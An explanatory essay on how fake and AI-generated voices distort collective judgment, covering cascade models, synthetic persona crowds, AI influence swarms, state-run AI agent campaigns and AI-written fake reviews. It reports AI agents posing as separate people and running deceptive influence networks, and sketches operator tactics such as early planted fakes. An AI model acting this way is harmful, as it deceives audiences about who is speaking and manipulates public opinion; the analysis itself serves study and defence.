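News reports often name their sources, which should make it easier to notice when several rely on the same one. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested this in five experiments, each with 240 people. In the first, two groups read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four positive articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

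The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, with readers asked to identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Japan again, counting only readers who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
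| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Forgetfulness doesn't explain the results, since participants could usually pick out the experts they had read about. Expertise doesn't fully explain them either, because the students in the second experiment could not check what they cited. But the evidence that people make no allowance for a shared source is weaker than the evidence that they make too little. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment was not statistically significant, but with only 79 participants, it may still be real. In the third experiment, people seemed to discount the shared source somewhat once the researchers excluded the most extreme ratings.

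The bear sighting was different because anyone can recognise a bear, and four reports that cite one witness plainly add up to one sighting. With an economic forecast, readers may suppose that each journalist judged the expert's argument before repeating it. Yousif and colleagues conclude that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly. They also cite a study in which more than 80 percent of blogs that deny climate change relied on a single person who had done no relevant research.

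It can be reasonable to give a repeated source extra weight. If four journalists independently decide that one economist is the best person to quote, their choice is evidence about her. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes argued this in a 2022 reply to the illusion of consensus. According to *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), people in that study often took repeated citation as a sign that the source was especially credible, and gave independent sources more weight only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent.

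This defence has limits. Suppose readers expect an ordinary expert to be right 70 percent of the time, but expect this one to be right 90 percent of the time because four journalists chose her. Her opinion then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds, as much as 2.6 ordinary experts would. Four ordinary experts who reached the same view separately would add more, about 3.4. The journalists' choices are also evidence about her only if they made them separately and on merit. If one operator picks the expert for a thousand personas, her popularity is evidence only of what the operator wanted.

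People may also be swayed less by each further repetition of the same source. In one of the 2025 experiments, participants saw up to ten invented social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. The supporting posts cited either the same expert throughout or a different one each time. Confidence rose equally in both groups over the first few posts, then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert and continued to rise for those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. The two experiments had 278 participants in total after exclusions, all judging a single topic, so they don't establish how general the pattern is. An operator can avoid the levelling off easily enough by having each persona cite a different expert or claim its own experience.

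### When everyone sees the same AI judgment

People can share a source even when no one copies others or poses as someone else. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) models a platform that attaches an AI's label, "real" or "fake", to each news story. Users judge the story one after another. Each sees the label and all the earlier judgments, and has a private impression that is right with probability q. The AI is right with probability α. Real and fake stories are equally common.

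Let L(α) and L(q) be what the label and one private impression are worth in log-odds. Suppose the label reads "real" and the first user's own impression is that the story is fake. Her log-odds that the story is real are

L(α) − L(q).

If α is at least q, this is zero or more, and she judges the story real anyway (the model lets the label decide ties). A user with the opposite impression would have done the same, so the cascade starts with the very first judgment. The condition for the crowd to lock onto the AI at once is therefore

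α ≥ q.

The AI only needs to be as accurate as one ordinary user, no matter how many users there are. (If users followed their own impression in a tie, as the buyers in the purifier example do, α would have to be strictly greater than q.) The label has the same effect as the magazine test published before anyone buys a purifier.

Below the threshold, users can still correct the AI. At q = 0.7, the crowd settles on the right answer 89 percent of the time when the label is right and 62 percent of the time when it is wrong. At or above the threshold, those figures become 100 percent and zero. So a more accurate AI can reduce the crowd's accuracy. Raising the AI's accuracy from 69 to 70 percent lowers the crowd's from about 80 percent to 70. Following the AI from the start beats the crowd's own partial learning only when the AI is right at least 84.5 percent of the time.

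In the model, an outsider can also badly misread the record, even when every user is a real person giving an honest opinion. Suppose a thousand users agree with a label that is right 85 percent of the time. Their agreement provides evidence of 1.73 in log-odds, about as much as two private impressions, and all of it comes from the label. An outsider who treats each judgment as a separate impression will think he has a thousand impressions.

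### How much people weigh the AI

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which groups of eleven people judged news stories in sequence. The experiment had 538 participants and 480 sequences. A third of the sequences had no AI label, a third showed one before people formed an impression, and a third showed one afterwards. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

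On those figures, one AI judgment was worth about 18 private impressions, so everyone should have followed the AI immediately, although that ratio is very sensitive to small errors in the 51.5 percent. Instead, when people saw the label after forming an impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression (0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.67). This agrees with the urn experiments, where people relied too much on the ball they had drawn themselves.

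However, they trusted the AI much more than they trusted each other. One AI judgment had the same influence as a lead of about 3.5 earlier judgments when the label appeared after people had formed an impression, and about 6.1 when it appeared before. These figures are averages, and participants differed widely. About 20 percent gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it from the start. About 46 percent gave their own impression clearly more weight, and the rest didn't fit clearly into either group.

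These estimates come from one experiment with 40 news stories, in which participants knew that the label came from an AI. They suggest why an operator might prefer to split a model into many personas. Participants gave one AI judgment as much weight as the judgments of three to six peers. If the same model posed as ten people and readers believed all ten were real, the same weights would give it the influence of ten peers. The experiment never showed anyone more than ten earlier judgments, so its results don't show whether a thousand personas would have a hundred times that influence. Most of the paper's proposed remedies, such as showing different users different AI judgments, have so far been tried only in simulations.

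### What counts as a synthetic crowd

A crowd is synthetic when one operator runs AI personas that pose as separate people. The effective number of sources in a crowd depends on what its members know. Being synthetic and having few sources don't always go together, as some borderline cases show.

| Case | Who is counted | What each voice knew | Is the audience misled? | Synthetic crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
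| A thousand personas on one model, posing as customers | One operator, a thousand times | What the model learned in training, or only its instructions | Yes | Yes |
| One person using AI to phrase a sincere view | One person, once | Whatever she knew | At most about who wrote the sentences | No |
| Real supporters posting a supplied text | Each supporter, once | Possibly only the text | Not about their number, perhaps about their independence | No |
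| A simulated poll, disclosed as such | Simulated respondents | What the model learned about such people | Not if the disclosure is clear and stays attached | No |
| AI agents that each tested the product | Agents, with one test each | Its own test result | Only if the agents pose as people or hide bad results | Only if they pose as people |

An operator who defends the thousand personas by pointing to their different ages, jobs and opinions is partly right. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. For all 16 models, two separate runs of the same model gave the same answer much more often than two people did. Even with a reward for answering differently, copies of a model matched 27 percent of the time, against 4 percent for people. Assigning personas to the models made them agree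 less.

But a persona changes the answers without adding any information about the purifier. A thousand runs can show very precisely how the model tends to answer, but they still come from one source. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. At that correlation, any number of copies would be worth fewer than three independent judges. That estimate assumes the personas are meant to answer accurately. If the operator has told them to praise the purifier, their praise contains no information about it.

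The easiest case is a person who uses AI only to phrase her own view, because the reader counts one voice and one person is behind it. An owner who writes poor English and asks an AI to tidy up her review still tells shoppers what she would have told them anyway. The case is harder if the AI also supplies the opinion. If a thousand owners each ask the same assistant what to think of their purifier and sincerely post the answer, they are in the same position as Lu and colleagues' users. They are real people rather than a synthetic crowd, but together their reviews may be worth only one or two sources. If the AI invents two years of trouble-free use for an owner who unpacked the machine yesterday, the review is false, though it is still one person's review.

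How much evidence supporters provide by posting a supplied text depends on what the reader wants to learn. If ten thousand people send their representative the same letter about a factory, the letters show that ten thousand people cared enough to send it. As evidence that the factory pollutes the river, the letters are about as strong as what their author knew, plus anything the senders knew from living nearby. The identical wording at least lets the reader see that the letters have a common source. If an organiser has an AI rewrite the letter in ten thousand styles, the number of senders is still accurate, but the reader loses that clue and the letters look like ten thousand separate observations of the river.

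In a disclosed simulated poll, a pollster asks a model to answer as a thousand imaginary voters and publishes the totals, making clear that no real people were polled. The sample size can still mislead readers. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the same calculation for a thousand simulated voters measures only how much the model's answers vary from run to run, not how far they are from real voters' views. If a newspaper then reports that "62 percent of voters" support a policy and leaves out the word "simulated", it presents its readers with a synthetic crowd, even though the pollster disclosed the simulation.

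Unlike the usual synthetic crowd, AI agents that each test a product may know more about it than most human reviewers. Suppose a company has 100 agents each run a piece of accounting software on a different set of books and report whether the totals came out right. Each report is a real observation. If the company posts the reports as reviews from 100 accountants, it creates a synthetic crowd and misleads readers about who is speaking, even if every result is accurate. Publishing them as tests by AI agents avoids this. The agents may still share blind spots. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 reports would be worth about five independent ones. Readers also need to know how many tests the company ran, because 100 successes mean much less if it ran 300 tests and left out the failures.

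## What fake voices do to a cascade

Everyone in the basic cascade model is a real person with a private signal. Poojary and Berry's *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* keeps the rest of that model but makes each visible voice fake with probability ε. A fake voice says yes whether the purifier is good or bad. A yes can be a purchase, a five-star rating or a recommendation. ε is the fake share, so at ε = 0.2 about one voice in five is fake.

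In their model everyone knows ε, the share of voices that are fake, but nobody can tell which ones are. Informed followers know this share and discount for it, while naive followers take every voice as real.

### Why a yes counts for less than a no

As long as people still go by their own signals, a yes comes either from a fake or from a real person with a favourable signal. Its probability is ε + (1 − ε)p if the purifier is good and ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p) if it is bad. For each yes, an informed follower therefore adds

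log( (ε + (1 − ε)p) / (ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p)) )

to the log-odds that the purifier is good. As ε grows, the ratio approaches one and a yes adds almost nothing.

Only a real person with an unfavourable signal says no. The probability of a no is (1 − ε)(1 − p) if the purifier is good and (1 − ε)p if it is bad. The factor 1 − ε cancels in the ratio of the two, so a no lowers the log-odds that the purifier is good by the full log(p/(1 − p)), however many fakes there are.

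Call the value of a yes η, measured in nos. An informed follower with an unfavourable signal buys only if the public lead outweighs that signal, which is worth exactly one no. A run of k yeses therefore starts a cascade only if kη is greater than 1. Setting η = 1/r gives the fake share at which r yeses stop being enough, which Poojary and Berry derived in their original paper:

ε_r = (α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1 + 1/r) − 1), where α = p/(1 − p).

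At p = 0.7, two yeses are no longer enough once the fake share reaches 31.4 percent. Three stop being enough at 48.1 percent, and four at 58.3 percent.

| Fake share | Value of a yes, in nos | Yeses in a row that start a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2 |
| 31.4% | 0.50 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 21 |

Followers with better private signals need longer runs of yeses before they ignore those signals. At p = 0.9, two yeses no longer outweigh a follower's private no once the fake share reaches 23 percent, because better signals add more weight to the private no than to a yes that may be fake.

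All of this assumes that followers can see when others decline. If a shop shows its sales but not how many people looked and left without buying, it hides the only choices that the fakes cannot dilute.

### A bad purifier, step by step

Suppose the purifier is bad and p = 0.7. Before any cascade starts, the next voice says yes with probability

f = ε + (1 − ε) × 0.3.

With no fakes, f is 0.3 and the line ends in a yes cascade 15.5 percent of the time. Now let the fake share rise to just under 31.4 percent. Then f is 0.52, and a yes is worth slightly more than half a no. The line can reach a yes cascade in two ways:

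- The first two voices both say yes, which has probability 0.52² = 0.27.
- The first three voices are no-yes-yes or yes-no-yes. Each has probability 0.48 × 0.27 = 0.13. The two yeses cancel the no, and the line is back where it started.

Any other opening leads to a cascade of refusals. If P is the chance of a yes cascade, then P = 0.27 + 0.26P, which gives P = 0.27/0.74, or about 36.5 percent.

When the fake share rises just past the threshold, two yeses fall just short of starting a cascade, so informed followers wait for a third. Three yeses in a row have probability 0.52³ = 0.14. A yes cascade is also still possible after a single no among the first four voices, as long as the no comes before the fourth. This has probability 3 × 0.48 × 0.14 = 0.20 and leaves yes ahead by half the weight of a no. Two more yeses are then enough, and the chance of a yes cascade from there is again 36.5 percent.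 The total chance is 0.14 + 0.20 × 0.365, or about 21.5 percent.

So an operator who adds a few more fakes at this point loses a large part of what the earlier ones achieved. Poojary and Berry prove that the same thing happens at every later threshold, though the drops are smaller. They also prove that just past a threshold, no real person in the line has a lower expected payoff than just before it, and most have a higher one. A good purifier's chance of a yes cascade also falls, from 85.2 to 76.5 percent, but a bad one's falls by more. Averaged over good and bad purifiers, the line's error rate drops from 25.7 to 22.5 percent.

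The table gives the chance that the line's first cascade is a yes cascade. Naive followers let one yes cancel one no, so the formula for a line without fakes, f²/(f² + (1 − f)²), gives this chance for them. At f = 0.52, it is 54 percent.

| Fake share | Bad purifier, informed | Bad purifier, naive | Good purifier, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Tiny but known | 13.8% | 15.5% | 75.1% |
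| 10% | 22.0% | 25.6% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 80.8% |
| Just under 31.4% | 36.5% | 54.0% | 85.2% |
| Just over 31.4% | 21.5% | 54.0% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 32.9% | 99.4% | 79.6% |
| Nearly 100% | 34.2% | nearly 100% | 79.8% |

The 54 percent figure probably makes naive followers look better than they are, because it counts only the first cascade. Once a cascade of refusals has started, informed followers know that every real person is refusing, so they recognise each new yes as a fake. If naive followers instead take the yes as a sign that someone had good evidence, the refusals eventually break down. Nothing breaks a yes cascade in this model, since the fakes never say no and the real people have stopped doing so. Under that assumption, naive followers all eventually buy the bad purifier.

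Naive followers are also overconfident. After a lead of two, they think the purifier is good with probability 84.5 percent. When 31.4 percent of the voices are fake, the true probability for a first yes cascade is 63 percent. Their average error across good and bad purifiers is then about 30 percent, the same as if they had used only their own signals. With more fakes than that, they would do better to ignore the crowd.

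Informed followers always gain something from looking at the crowd. Even when nearly every voice is fake, their average error is about 27 percent, because the rare nos still count in full, and so does their absence. At very high fake shares, a stretch of voices long enough for unbroken yeses to start a cascade would contain an average of 1.48 nos if the purifier were bad and 0.64 if it were good. The chance that it contains none is 23 percent for a bad purifier and 53 percent for a good one. The final figures are higher because the line can recover from an occasional no. Followers may need to read an enormous number of worthless voices to learn this much.

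### What honest voices lose

Informed followers protect themselves from fakes by giving less weight to everyone who says yes, including honest people. At a fake share of 50 percent, it takes four satisfied owners to outweigh one dissatisfied owner.

Even very rare fakes do harm. Suppose one voice in a million is fake and everyone knows it. A yes now counts for slightly less than a no, so after one of each, the line's lead is very slightly below zero. One more no starts a cascade of refusals, but one more yes leaves the lead below where a single yes would have put it, so a yes cascade needs two yeses in a row or a longer recovery.

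If the purifier is good, call its chance from this position x. The next voice must be a yes. After that, either another yes finishes the job or a no returns the line to the same position, so

x = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3x),

and x is 0.62. The first two voices both say yes with probability 0.49 and disagree with probability 0.42. The good purifier's overall chance is therefore 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.62, or about 75 percent, down from 84.5. The bad purifier's chance falls as well, from 15.5 to 13.8 percent, so a very small number of known fakes works against whoever planted them. On average, though, the line is wrong 19.4 percent of the time instead of 15.5.

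Suspicion does the most harm when it is mistaken. Suppose buyers assume that half of all voices are an operator's fakes, which always say yes, but one seller has a good purifier and plants no fakes. Her real customers say yes 70 percent of the time, but buyers give each yes only 0.32 times the weight of a no. By the same calculation as before, her purifier has a 38 percent chance of a yes cascade. If she had made half the voices fake, as buyers expect, the chance would have been 79 percent. Buyers discount her yeses whether or not she cheats, which gives her a strong reason to cheat.

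### How far the jumps depend on ties

The model has sharp drops because every signal has one of two values and the same strength. Whole groups of people are therefore close to indifferent between buying and refusing at the same moment, and a tiny change in the weight of a yes changes what all of them do. Real signals vary more than this, so there is no reason to expect fakes to stop working at exactly 31.4 percent in a real market.

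The damage from a tiny fake share has the same origin, and it can occur without fakes. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) studies a line of real people whose favourable and unfavourable signals can differ in strength. When both signals are right 70 percent of the time, the line ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.84. When their strengths differ very slightly, the probability drops to 0.75, averaged over good and bad products. Equally strong signals cancel exactly when they disagree, which gives the line a fresh start, and any slight imbalance removes this effect. A planner with a small budget for better information can therefore do harm by improving only one of the two signals.

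Fakes can even help if people follow the crowd when they are torn between it and their own signal, a case Poojary and Berry study in *Welfare effects of ex-ante bias and tie-breaking rules on Observational Learning*. With no fakes, everyone copies the first person, and the line is right only 70 percent of the time. Fakes make the first yes a little doubtful, so the second person consults her own signal after seeing it. Under this rule, no fake share below 100 percent leaves any real person worse off, and the line as a whole learns more.

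The result is similar when torn people follow their own signals but everyone starts with a very slight preference for buying. At p = 0.7, the line without fakes is right about 75 percent of the time, and a tiny share of fakes raises this to about 81 percent by offsetting the initial preference. So whether a small number of fakes helps or hurts depends on details that nobody could observe in a real crowd.

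Fakes on both sides also soften the jumps. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, adds voices that always say no, such as one-star reviews from a rival, so a no also loses some of its weight. With 20 percent yes-fakes and 10 percent no-fakes at p = 0.7, a yes carries 0.61 times the weight of a private signal and a no 0.76 times. In Han's simulations, more no-fakes generally meant fewer yes cascades for a bad product and a smoother curve. Han plots results only for bad products, but a rival's fakes presumably drive some buyers away from good ones too.

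Real people's signals vary in strength, and the urn experiments suggest that people don't calculate precisely. If the fake share rose slightly, only the few people who were nearly undecided would change their choice, so the drops would probably smooth into a gentle curve. Smith and Sørensen's model of varied signals included "crazy" people who always make the same choice, but they did not examine how the number of such people affects the outcome. The difference in weight between a yes and a no is a much safer conclusion, because it requires only that the fakes are all on one side and that real people's choices still reveal some information.

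### When nobody knows the fake share

An informed follower needs to know ε, the share of reviews that are fake, but a real shopper has to guess it. The consequences of guessing are easiest to see without herding. Suppose the site hides all reviews until each buyer has posted her own, so that every real review reflects one private signal. If those signals are right 70 percent of the time (p = 0.7), a bad purifier gets a positive review from 30 percent of real buyers, and fakes raise its overall share of positive reviews to 0.3 + 0.7ε.

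A naive reader goes with the majority. If the fake share is above 28.6 percent, most reviews of a bad purifier are positive, and the more of them she reads, the surer she becomes that it is good. A reader who assumes a fake share of 20 percent can still recognize a bad purifier when the true share is as high as 44 percent, and one who assumes 50 percent can do so up to 66 percent. But the second reader will also reject a good purifier whenever the true share is below about 20 percent.

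These margins are fairly generous, so a rough idea of ε is often enough. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who choose in sequence. In Bohren's model, some people, the followers, see the earlier choices, while others have only their private signals. Those others keep adding new information, so there is always enough information to find the truth eventually. But followers may misjudge how many people before them were also followers.

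If followers are roughly right about how many followers there are, they learn the truth. If they greatly underestimate the number, they count repeated information as new and may settle permanently on either the right or the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they give too little weight to choices that agree with the crowd and too much to choices that don't, so their beliefs never settle. In one of Bohren's examples, permanent error becomes possible once more than 10 percent of people are followers, if the followers underestimate that share badly enough.

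Bohren's misjudged voices are real people, so the comparison with fake ones is loose. But naive followers take the first of these mistakes further, finding new information in voices that contain none. Laboratory evidence suggests that people tend to make this mistake. Bohren cites an experiment in which one participant had a more accurate signal than the rest and should have trusted it over the crowd. These experts broke 65 percent of runs of two identical choices but only 15 percent of runs of five or more, as though they had treated each repetition as new evidence.

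A health agency facing a false rumour about vaccines, for example, would need to respond differently to the two mistakes. If people overcount repeated choices, the agency has to publish early, because a later correction must be stronger or more frequent to overturn the crowd's belief. If people undercount them, it has to keep publishing, because even a correct consensus will keep collapsing. In the standard cascade model, a late correction works as well as an early one. Sustained fake agreement makes delay more harmful if people believe it is real.

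Not knowing ε at all is worse than having a slightly wrong estimate of it. Suppose 79 percent of a very large number of independent reviews say yes. That figure could come from a good purifier with a fake share of 30 percent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) or a bad purifier with a fake share of 70 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and more reviews can't separate the two cases. Either purifier could produce any result above 70 percent, while only a bad one could produce a lower result. The reader's conclusion therefore depends entirely on which fake share she finds more plausible.

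### An operator who plans ahead

In Poojary and Berry's model, fakes arrive at random, but an operator can choose when to post. Two fake yeses planted before the first real buyer are certain to start a cascade among naive followers. They also start one among informed followers who think that fakes arrive at random and make up less than 31.4 percent of the line. If 9,998 real people come afterwards, the fake share of the whole line is 0.02 percent, and followers who know that exact figure could still all be following the two fakes.

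Followers who assume more voices are fake are harder to sway, but the number of yeses needed to sway them stays small. If they believe that 90 percent of voices are fake, the operator needs 21 yeses at the start. An operator who can generate personas can easily supply that many, though recruiting 21 real people would be hard.

Planting a fake purchase doesn't work if buyers expect it. *Seeding the Herd* (Chen and Papanastasiou, 2021) models a seller who knows more about the product than the buyers do and can plant a fake purchase to influence them. In the purifier example, if buyers suspect nothing, one fake first purchase raises a bad purifier's chance of a yes cascade from 15.5 to 40.9 percent, and a good one's from 84.5 to 95.3 percent. If buyers are certain that every seller plants the first purchase, they ignore it. The second person then chooses as though she were first, and the chances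 return to 15.5 and 84.5 percent. Buyers also ignore an honest seller's first sale, even though it is real.

Chen and Papanastasiou then introduce measures to detect and punish manipulation, with three results:

- Tougher measures often lead to more manipulation and higher prices.
- Very tough measures can stop manipulation altogether, but neither the seller nor the buyers end up better off than with no measures at all.
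- In many cases, measures of intermediate strength leave both sides better off.

The weights above help explain the first result. Enforcement that removes most fakes also makes buyers trust the remaining voices more. If a crackdown cuts the fake share from 50 to 10 percent and buyers know it, the weight of a yes rises from 0.32 to 0.80 of the weight of a no. Each fake that gets through is then two and a half times as persuasive, so the temptation to plant one grows along with the penalty. The purifier example suggests how the second result can come about, since buyers who expect a fake first purchase and ignore it learn just as much as buyers who never see one.

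These results concern a seller who sets a price and buyers who correctly anticipate what the seller will do. Naive buyers would benefit considerably from complete deterrence, since they are the ones the fakes mislead. Someone who spreads a political rumour has no price to adjust, so there is little reason to expect intermediate measures to bring the same benefits there.

### What cheap fakes change

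As fakes get cheaper, an operator can afford to make them a larger share of the crowd. This does limited harm to informed followers, whose average error rises from 15.5 percent with no fakes to about 27 percent when nearly everyone is fake. It harms naive followers much more, because the first cascade becomes almost certain to favour whatever the operator is selling.

Low costs also make the share of fake reviews harder to guess. The reader who saw 79 percent yeses could once have concluded that the purifier was good, because nobody would pay enough people to fake 70 percent of its reviews. If a thousand personas cost little more than ten, she can no longer rule out that many fakes. The fake share may also vary by product, depending on whether anyone ran a campaign, so even an accurate average for the whole site wouldn't help her much in judging this purifier.

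The third change affects the details that readers use to pick out real people. A long review with photographs and a complaint about the filter used to be good evidence of a real owner, mainly because it took time to write. Suppose that half of all reviewers are fake, and that 40 percent of real reviewers and 2 percent of fake ones write such a review. The fake share among detailed reviews is then under 5 percent, and a yes carries 0.90 times the weight of a no. If an AI system adds the details to every fake review with no extra effort, the fake share rises to 71 percent and a yes carries only 0.16 times the weight of a no. A reader who knows these figures should then give a real owner who describes her purifier in detail less weight than someone who wrote "works fine".

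## What AI-made crowds have done so far, in the field and in experiments

A shopper who wants to discount fake voices needs to know roughly how many there are and how well they pass for people. Platforms, reporters and researchers now have part of the answer. They have found large networks of fake accounts, including some that AI agents run almost unaided, but they have much less evidence that these networks have changed anyone's opinion.

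### From botnets to swarms

The operator of an older botnet scheduled many accounts to post or like much the same thing, hoping that a platform's ranking system would mistake the activity for popularity. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article that later appeared in *Science*, describe what they expect to replace it. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that

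- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need very little human oversight, and
- can operate on several platforms.

Investigators usually find botnets by looking for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. The accounts in an AI swarm can differ in slang, rhythm and apparent personality even though one operator runs them all. The crowd still counts as one source at most, but readers lose the clues that would have revealed this.

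Some of what the article describes has already happened. AI-written text has shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Most of the rest is projection. Schroeder and his 21 co-authors think one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations of a message, and stay in a community long enough to change its norms. They call the resulting harms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", and they list several things that could limit the damage, including public scepticism, a return to verified news outlets, and the platforms' interest in keeping their users.

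They also expect some operators to welcome exposure, because people who learn that a crowd was fake start to doubt real ones. In the cascade model with fake voices, buyers who wrongly suspect an honest seller also discount her real customers.

### Campaigns that platforms and reporters have found

The closest match to a swarm so far comes from September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report, describes how Iran, China and groups in Israel each released AI agents on social media, hundreds in all. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false political posts, and coordinated the messages with very little human help. As described, the campaigns have at least three of the five features in Schroeder and colleagues' definition. The reporters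 relied on unnamed US officials and on security researchers, and they describe the campaigns as crude.

The largest number comes from X, which announced in August 2026 that it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, as reported in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Only about 200 of them were posting about American opposition to AI data centres, the subject that made the news. X didn't say what the rest were doing, how many people saw any of the posts, or whether an AI system wrote them. The 200,000 figure is therefore little help in estimating the fake share of the data centre debate. For that we would need to know how many fake accounts and how many real people took part.

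The 200 accounts argued that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid. TechRadar notes that data support many of these concerns. Fake support for a true claim still does harm because it gives opponents a reason to dismiss the real supporters. Republicans have called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese operation, although TechRadar reports that Republicans lead 55 percent of that opposition.

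In June 2026 OpenAI reported a similar operation, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". AI authorship is certain in that case, because OpenAI found the operators among its own users. The operators, who were probably Chinese, used ChatGPT to produce posts and other material against American data centres.

An operator can also invent a few voices that seem to know more than the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators used fake journalists and a fake think tank to spread their messages, and the Iranian one also posted comments in bulk. Since a first mover who seems slightly better informed can start a cascade alone, one trusted fake expert may have as much effect as many fake shoppers.

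Propagandists also use AI for office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Counts of "AI-enabled" operations can include such uses, so they shouldn't be read as counts of synthetic crowds.

### Fake reviews and what they cost

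Product reviews come closest to the purifier example, and researchers have better data on them. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens of output from the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, and $0.0006 for the same amount from GPT-4o mini in July 2024. A token is about three quarters of a word, so the output for a thousand 75-word reviews cost about 20 cents at the first price and 6 cents at the second. The operator also needs accounts that the platform will accept, and those probably cost far more than the text.

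Lerman and colleagues studied whether businesses take advantage of such prices, using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, where customers rate companies. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience, which makes them harder to fake. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews just before and just after OpenAI cut a price or released a model. If fakers were using the new models, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones.

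In the week after a new AI model or a price cut, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. The change was small and came mainly after new models, perhaps because the text was already so cheap that a lower price made no difference. It was strongest for the companies with the most reviews and those with the fewest.

The researchers think companies were probably attacking their rivals. That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Unhappy customers who finally complain because a new model makes writing easy would produce the same pattern, provided that they mostly post without verification. The researchers also saw only the reviews that Trustpilot had not removed. Trustpilot removes about 6 percent as fake, and it may be better at catching companies that praise themselves than companies that attack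 rivals. Because the researchers measured only changes around each event, they can't say how many reviews on the site are AI-written.

If the extra fakes really are negative, followers should discount one-star reviews instead and give five-star reviews their full weight. At a fake share of 10 percent and p = 0.7, a one-star review would have only 0.80 times the weight of a five-star one. A shopper who has learned to distrust praise would then be distrusting the more reliable reviews.

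### Telling AI reviews from real ones

Readers can hardly protect themselves by picking out the fakes. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in the United Kingdom 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT o1 had written the other half. The participants knew their job was to find the fakes, yet they were right only 50.8 percent of the time. Their confidence averaged 67 percent and was unrelated to their accuracy.

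They judged 65.8 percent of the real reviews and 64.2 percent of the fake ones to be real. Suppose a shopper with the same ability starts with a pile of reviews that is half fake and discards every review she thinks is fake. She loses about a third of the real reviews, and 49.4 percent of the reviews she keeps are fake, which is about what she would get by discarding a third of the pile at random.

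Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to accept fake negative ones, which would help a company that wanted to attack a rival.

AI systems were no better than people at spotting fake reviews. Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading chatbots of early 2025, which were right between 36 and 50 percent of the time. The chatbots labeled nearly everything real and caught only 9 percent of the fakes, compared with 36 percent for people. Grok-3 flagged none. The test used only 50 reviews, so the exact figures could easily shift, and all of these models are now old. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes, but operators can also use them to write fakes.

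Platforms can use more than the wording of a short review to detect fakes. Trustpilot says its automated systems check hundreds of data points, including unusual or coordinated behaviour, and find about 82 percent of the fakes it removes. That figure does not account for fakes Trustpilot never finds.

### Whether the campaigns have changed opinions

The main reason to doubt that fake crowds change minds comes from a campaign that predates generative AI. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to pose as Americans on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eady and others that detected no effect of the agency's posts on opinions or turnout. The study also found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to those posts.

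Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes both limits. Their argument addresses the 2016 result only if a shortage of posts limited the campaign. If the difficulty was getting strangers to read the posts at all, producing more of them would not solve it. An AI swarm might avoid this problem by finding and joining receptive communities, but the article only projects that ability.

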